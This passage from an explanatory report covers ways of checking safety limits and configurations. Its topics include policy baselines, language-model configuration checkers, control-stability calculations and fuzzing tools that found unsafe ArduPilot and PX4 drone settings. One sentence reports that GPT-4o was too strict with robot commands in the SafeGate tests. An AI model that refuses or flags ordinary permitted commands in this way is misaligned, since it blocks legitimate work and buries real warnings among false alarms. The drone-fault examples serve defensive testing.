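The proof is reliable only if the baseline is correct. If the clinic had also written "*" in the baseline, the solver would have found no difference and missed the original mistake. A baseline can also go out of date. If the receptionists start saving scanned forms with patients' names in the leaflets folder, strangers can read the forms even though the policy still matches the baseline exactly.

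Some baselines are simple enough that there is little risk of getting them wrong. AWS uses the method to warn customers about publicly accessible storage, and "no public access" means the same for almost every customer. It is much harder to write down what each program in a bank should be able to read. At Capital One, a baseline copied from the existing permissions would have approved them, however excessive they were.

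A proof also applies only to the policies that the solver received. The administrator still has to confirm by readback that the same policies are in force.

### Language models as checkers

All of these checks need someone to write down what is correct, as a range, rule, test or baseline. Language models could reduce this work because they were trained on manuals and help forums that explain what particular settings do.

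Ciri, a research tool, was one of the first systematic attempts to check configurations with a language model. Lian, Chen and colleagues described it in *Large Language Models as Configuration Validators* (2025), first released in 2023. Ciri gives the model the configuration file and some examples of correct and incorrect settings. It prompts the model several times to identify which parameters are wrong and explain why, then combines the answers by vote.

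Voting helps if the mistakes are random. Suppose that each answer is wrong 20% of the time and that Ciri asks three times. The majority is wrong if two or three answers are wrong:

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ ≈ 10%

But if the model gets a setting wrong because its training data didn't cover that setting, it will probably be wrong all three times, and the vote will make the answer look more certain than it is.

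The study tested eight language models on configurations from ten widely used open-source systems. It found the approach promising, but the models had trouble with certain types of error and were biased towards popular parameters. That bias is a particular problem for safety limits. The right speed beside one factory's bench may appear only in that factory's risk assessment, whereas thousands of people have written about the settings of a common database.

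*LLMSecConfig* (2025), by Ye, Le and Babar, describes a later system that uses the language model more narrowly. Conventional scanning tools find security faults in configurations for Kubernetes, software that manages programs across many computers, and the model then writes the repairs. In a test on 1,000 real configurations, the repairs succeeded in 94% of cases and rarely introduced new faults. This division works well because the scanner applies the same written rules every time and can recheck the repaired file, but it still misses faults that no rule covers.

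A language model can also be too strict, as GPT-4o was with robot commands in the 2026 SafeGate tests. Reviewing a configuration file is a different task, but false alarms would be a problem there too. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 settings are wrong, and a model finds nine of them but also flags 5% of the correct ones. Engineers would receive about 59 warnings, and only nine would be real. They might soon dismiss warnings without reading them, as traders did at Citigroup.

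GPT-4o and the models that Ciri used are much weaker than those available in late 2026, so a current model would probably find more errors and raise fewer false alarms. The errors it can find still depend on the information it is given. Given only the file with the robot's speed, a good model should flag 25 m/s and might flag 1.25 m/s beside a workbench. It needs the risk assessment to identify 0.35 m/s as a mistake. It cannot detect that the controller is still using 0.4 m/s unless it can read the controller's memory.

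A language model could check documents against each other for contradictions that fixed rules would miss. Given both the risk assessment and the drawing of the tool, it might flag that the assessment was based on rounded edges but the drawing shows a sharp one. An engineer can confirm such a warning in minutes by looking at the tool. If the model flags nothing, the engineer still has to measure the contact pressure, because the drawing may not match the tool on the robot.

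## Testing limits against how the machine behaves

Some faults appear only when the machine runs. A setting can have the right type and unit, lie inside its documented range, match the approved file and still make the machine unsafe. This happens when the documented range is wrong, which a range check on the file can't detect.

### How a permitted value can make a machine unstable

When a gust pushes a drone off its path, the controller steers it back. A setting called the gain, K, determines how strongly the controller reacts. The drone returns slowly if the gain is low, but if the gain is high, it overshoots, corrects in the other direction and overshoots again, and the swings may grow until it crashes.

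The Routh-Hurwitz criterion, a test from control theory, shows at what gain the swings start to grow. Engineers first describe the machine and its controller with a polynomial. Suppose that for one machine it is:

s³ + 3s² + 2s + K

The values of s that make this polynomial zero describe how the machine moves after a disturbance. If they all have a negative real part, every disturbance dies away and the machine is stable. By the criterion, this happens for a polynomial s³ + as² + bs + c only if a, b and c are all positive and a × b is greater than c. Here, K must therefore be above 0 and below 3 × 2 = 6.

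| K | What happens to a swing |
|---|---|
| 1 | Halves every 2.1 seconds |
| 3 | Halves every 4.2 seconds |
| 5 | Halves every 14 seconds |
| 6 | Stays the same size |
| 10 | Doubles every 4.5 seconds |

If the manual gives a gain range of 0 to 10, two-fifths of the permitted values are unstable. The software would accept a gain of 8, and so would a reviewer who checked it against the manual.

The limit of 6 also depends on the other numbers in the polynomial. If a different payload changed the 3 to a 2, the limit would fall to 2 × 2 = 4. A machine that had worked with a gain of 5 would become unstable without any change to the gain. A fixed range of 0 to 4 would be safe for both payloads but would rule out gains that work with the first.

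The calculation is exact only for a simplified, linear model. Real motors have a maximum thrust and real sensors have noise, so engineers need to find the actual boundary by running the machine or a simulation of it. *Stress Testing Control Loops in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2023) describes a method for generating tests that break the model's assumptions. The method worked on a drone, an aircraft and an electric motor.

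### Finding the boundary in simulation

Most of this research uses ArduPilot and PX4, two free control programs for drones and other vehicles. In 2019, Kim, Kim and colleagues, in *RVFUZZER*, described a tool that searches for unsafe values automatically. To find the upper limit of a parameter, it works as follows:

1. It leaves all other parameters at their defaults and sets this one halfway between its default and its maximum.
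2. It flies a simulated drone around a course with sharp turns.
3. It compares the drone's position, speed and angle with what the controller was aiming for. If the average difference over part of the flight is too large, the value counts as unstable.
4. After a stable flight it tries a higher value, and after an unstable one a lower value, each time halving the remaining interval.

For the gain in the example, with a default of 1 and a maximum of 10, the tool would try 5.5, 7.75, 6.63 and 6.06. Only the first is stable, so four flights would place the limit between 5.5 and 6.06. But at 6.06, a swing takes about four minutes to double in size, so a short flight might look stable.

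RVFuzzer found 89 faults in the two programs, of which 26 were errors in the documented ranges. In the other 63, the range check was missing or faulty, so the program accepted values it should have rejected. One PX4 parameter had a documented range of 0 to 1, but the simulated drone became unstable at 0.1, so 90% of the range was unsafe.

A faulty check in ArduPilot could leave a drone stuck at a low speed. When an operator entered a new speed, the program was supposed to check whether that speed was high enough, but it checked the current speed instead. It also used a minimum of 1 m/s, although the documented minimum was 0.2 m/s. An operator who slowed the drone to 0.2 m/s could not speed it up again. The developers corrected the comparison and lowered the minimum in the code to 0.2 m/s.

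### Values that are safe alone but not together

RVFuzzer also varies the other parameters, setting each to its lowest, default or highest value. In PX4, one parameter limits how fast a drone may pitch, or tilt forwards and backwards. With the other parameters at their defaults, the drone was stable at any value from 6.7 to the maximum of 1,800. When other pitch settings were high, it was unstable at values above about 220, which raised the unsafe share of the range from 0.4% to 88%.

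Wind can also change the safe range. ArduPilot's limit on how far a drone may lean had no unsafe values in still air or a moderate wind, but 13% of its range was unsafe in a strong wind. A drone that may lean only slightly cannot push hard enough against the wind to make a sharp turn.

The number of combinations to test grows quickly with the number of parameters. Testing one parameter with each of the others at its lowest, default or highest value takes 3⁵ = 243 combinations when there are six parameters, and more than a billion when there are 20.

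In *Control Parameters Considered Harmful*, Han, Ma and colleagues (2021) reduced the number of simulated flights by first screening settings with a machine-learning model, trained on flight logs to predict a drone's next movement. A search program repeatedly altered and recombined the values of 20 ArduPilot settings to find the combinations that the model predicted would cause the largest deviations. The researchers simulated only the most suspicious combinations and confirmed that 2,036 of 2,319 were unsafe.

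The same researchers found a weakness in RVFuzzer's halving method, which works only if every value beyond the first unstable one is also unstable. For a parameter that describes the position of a motion sensor, the value −2.5 gave a stable flight, so the method skipped everything between −2.5 and the default of 0, including unsafe settings between −1 and 0.

In 564 of the confirmed cases, ArduPilot detected the bad settings on the ground and blocked take-off, but accepted the same settings once the drone was in the air. An engineer who tested the check only before flight would have concluded that it worked.

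A newer tool found two ArduPilot settings that are harmless separately but can crash a drone when combined. *ADGFUZZ* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) explains how. One setting is the battery's maximum voltage. If it is set to 45.42 V but the battery supplies 42 V, ArduPilot treats the battery as run down and strengthens the motor commands by about 8%. This also strengthens the corrections that slow some motors to keep the drone level, which can reduce the command for one motor to zero.

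That motor then runs at the minimum signal, which is the second setting. If the minimum is low enough, the motor's electronics treat the signal as lost and stop the motor. The drone then falls, although both values are within their documented ranges. An operator may think that a lower minimum only makes the propellers idle more slowly.

### Testing against written rules

A stable machine can still react at the wrong moment. PGFuzz, a tool by Kim, Ozmen and colleagues (2021), tests vehicles against safety rules that people write as logical formulas, which can include times. The tool looks for commands, settings and conditions that make a vehicle break a rule.

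Suppose a rule requires a vehicle to enter its emergency mode when the engine is hotter than 100 °C. The configuration file correctly contains the number 100, but the program receives the temperature in degrees Fahrenheit, and the developers forgot to convert it. The emergency mode therefore starts at 100 °F, or about 38 °C, when the engine is barely warm. No check of the file would find the mistake, even if the file stated "100 °C", because the mistake is in the program that uses the number.

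A simulated flight with the engine at 60 °C would reveal the mistake. A test that went straight to 120 °C would miss it, because the emergency mode would start as expected. The tester has to try temperatures on both sides of the limit. The opposite mix-up would be more dangerous. If the program compared a threshold of 212 °F with a temperature in Celsius, the engine could reach 212 °C before the emergency mode started.

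PGFuzz depends on somebody having written the rule. Wang and Zheng's team describe an ArduPilot fault that it would probably miss, because people rarely write down a rule as obvious as what counts as reaching a waypoint. ArduPilot measured a drone's progress by an imaginary point that moved along the planned route. A limit in the code kept this point moving at no less than 10% of the normal rate, even when the wind held the drone back. The program could therefore mark a waypoint as reached while the drone was still hundreds of metres away. The developers fixed this by changing the limit from 0.1 to 0.

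Testers also need to check what happens after a limit triggers a reaction. *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions* (2026) describes a tool that sets off emergency functions in simulated drones, including some triggered by a geofence. The tool imitates a pilot's stick movements, varies their timing, and then identifies the smallest combinations of conditions that cause a failure. A geofence might work in every test without a pilot but fail when a pilot tries to take over just as it triggers.

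### What the newer tools have found

RouthSearch combines the stability calculation with simulated flights. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *RouthSearch*, applied it to three settings that determine how a drone responds to the present error, the accumulated past error and the rate at which the error is changing. Engineers call these P, I and D. In the simplified model, the drone is stable only if I is positive, both brackets below are positive, and:

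(P + a₁) × (D + a₂) > I

The constants a₁ and a₂ depend on the drone and its flight mode. In the formula, the upper limit of I changes with P and D, so no single range for I can be right. RouthSearch starts from this theoretical boundary. It keeps P fixed, moves through the values of D in small steps, and raises or lowers I at each step until it finds where simulated flights change from stable to unstable.

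In one test, the researchers set P, I and D to 0.1, 0.8 and 0.4, all within ArduPilot's documented ranges. They then told the drone to return home and land. It circled its home position without getting close enough to start the landing, and the program had no instructions for that case.

Across eight flight modes, an average of 92% of the settings that RouthSearch marked as unsafe were unsafe in simulation. It missed 15.3% of the unsafe settings, so a drone that used RouthSearch's boundaries to filter settings would still accept about one unsafe setting in seven.

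*ConTest*, published in November 2025, also uses control theory. It relies on Lyapunov functions, which work somewhat like a measure of energy. If the function's value keeps falling, the machine is settling down. ADGFuzz instead analyses the program's source code to find which settings affect the same calculation, then tests those settings together.

| Tool | Programs tested | Faults found | Developers' response |
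|---|---|---|---|
| RVFuzzer (2019) | ArduPilot, PX4 | 89, of which 87 new | 8 confirmed, 7 of them fixed |
| RouthSearch (2025) | ArduPilot, PX4 | 3 | 1 acknowledged |
| ConTest (2025) | ArduPilot, PX4 | 253, of which 58 new | 54 acknowledged |
| ADGFuzz (2026) | ArduPilot | 87, of which 78 new | 16 confirmed for fixing |

These counts are a poor way to rank the tools, because the researchers counted different things. More than half of ADGFuzz's faults were crashes of the control software, which have little to do with a wrong range. RouthSearch found only three faults, but it also found an average of 3,853 unsafe combinations of settings per flight mode in 48 hours, compared with 449 for a version of PGFuzz adapted to the same task.

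The number of unsafe combinations depends on how finely the researchers divide the ranges. For ArduPilot's braking mode, the number rose from 4,012 with coarse steps to 36,584 with steps a tenth as large and 374,578 with the finest steps, although the drone was equally safe in all three cases.

### Errors in the simulator

Of the 87 faults that ADGFuzz found, the researchers reproduced 45 on real vehicles. The other 42 occurred only in the simulator, because they involved settings that real vehicles do not have. The simulator can also miss real faults, because it does not accurately simulate sensor noise, hardware delays, failing motors or electrical problems.

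Han and colleagues confirmed 106 unsafe configurations on real drones, about 5% of those that had failed in simulation. They do not say how many others they tested on real drones, so the 5% figure does not show how often the simulator's results were correct.

The program that checks each flight can also be wrong. In ArduPilot's circling mode, about a quarter of the settings that RouthSearch marked as unsafe were safe. The researchers attribute this to an oversensitive test that treated small, harmless deviations as faults. The test also has to cover enough of the flight. In a similar PX4 mode, a version that examined only a short stretch at a time matched human judgments in 28.5% of cases, compared with 97.3% when it examined the whole flight.

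Some apparent faults are the expected result of a setting the operator chose. For example, a drone cannot stay in the air if its maximum motor output is set very low. Wang and Zheng's team removed such cases by hand. A stricter range for that setting might still be useful, but the right range would depend on the drone's weight.

Simulation is cheaper and safer than crashing drones, but it still takes a long time. The three ArduPilot settings in the RouthSearch study have about 6 million combinations, and one simulated test takes hundreds of seconds. Even at 100 seconds each, testing them all one after another would take 19 years. RouthSearch tested a coarser selection of combinations for its eight flight modes, which still took about 7,000 hours of processor time.

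### Provoking limits on the real machine

A test on the finished machine includes the real payload, sensors and delays. The FAA's test flights after the Guam crash revealed a blocked area that nobody had known about. During commissioning, engineers can trigger each limit on purpose, as ABB's users do when they validate a robot, and measure what happens.

Suppose a drone crosses a geofence at 10 m/s, takes half a second to react and then slows by 4 m/s every second. It travels 5 m before it starts to brake and another 12.5 m before it stops, so the fence has to be at least 17.5 m from the nearest person. At 5 m/s, the same drone stops within 5.6 m. An engineer who tested only the slower speed and doubled the result would place the fence more than 6 m too close. The engineer can run the full-speed test more safely by temporarily moving the fence to the middle of an empty field, then restoring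 the real fence and reading back its settings.

Engineers can also provoke instability on purpose. In one version of the Ziegler-Nichols method, a classical way to tune controllers, they raise the gain until the machine swings steadily, then set the gain to about half that value. In the earlier example, the swings would become steady at a gain of 6, and the engineer would choose 3. If the payload then reduced the limit to 4, the machine would still be stable.

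A pass-or-fail result would hide this difference. A gain of 5 also passes, because the swings eventually die away, but they take 14 seconds to halve. Recording that time would show the engineer that the machine is close to its limit.

Provoking a fault can be dangerous when the emergency function depends on the setting under test. Han and colleagues flew a real drone with a configuration that had failed in simulation, and it drifted off its route. When they switched it to landing mode, it could not stabilise itself and kept drifting. A test like this needs a net, a tether or an independent way to cut the power.

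Engineers also run few real tests. By the rule of thumb used earlier for AI models, a machine that stops successfully 20 times in a row could still fail up to about 15% of the time. Those tests cover only the weather and payload of that day. Engineers can use simulation to find the worst combinations of conditions and save the real tests for those, as long as the simulator includes whatever makes those combinations dangerous.

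### Whether the faults predict accidents

These studies show that certain settings can make a drone crash, but not how often people choose them, so the share of a range that is unsafe doesn't give the probability of an accident. A parameter with 2% unsafe values that every owner adjusts could cause more crashes than one with 90% unsafe values that everybody leaves at a safe default.

The evidence from accidents is weak. The RouthSearch paper cites several sources to show that bad P, I and D settings are dangerous. One is a forum post by a user who had a crash while adjusting them. The paper also cites the drone show in Melbourne, but investigators found that the wind was more than twice the manufacturer's limit.

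The number of faults that developers confirm is also weak evidence. They had confirmed 8 of the 87 new faults RVFuzzer found when its paper appeared, and 16 of the 87 ADGFuzz found. Kim and Kim's team explain that developers need time to check each fault on many kinds of vehicle and in many conditions. Some developers may also think that nobody would choose a value that triggers the fault.

Some tools work backwards from a failure to the settings that may have caused it. *CaRE* (2023) builds a model of how a robot's settings affect its performance, then identifies the settings with the largest effect on the fault. The paper reports that a model learned on one robot could be transferred to others. Identifying these settings could help an investigator who has hundreds of parameters to consider, but a large effect in the model would not prove that a setting caused a particular accident.

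Drone flight logs could provide better evidence, because they can record the settings along with the drone's movements. Researchers could collect logs from crashes and from uneventful flights of similar drones, and check what share of each group used settings that a tool had marked unsafe. If the share was 5% for crashes and 1% for the other flights, the tool would be finding settings that matter. If the shares were equal, most of its warnings would probably concern faults that rarely cause crashes. The researchers would have to use the settings from before the drone got into trouble, since a pilot may change them while trying to save it.
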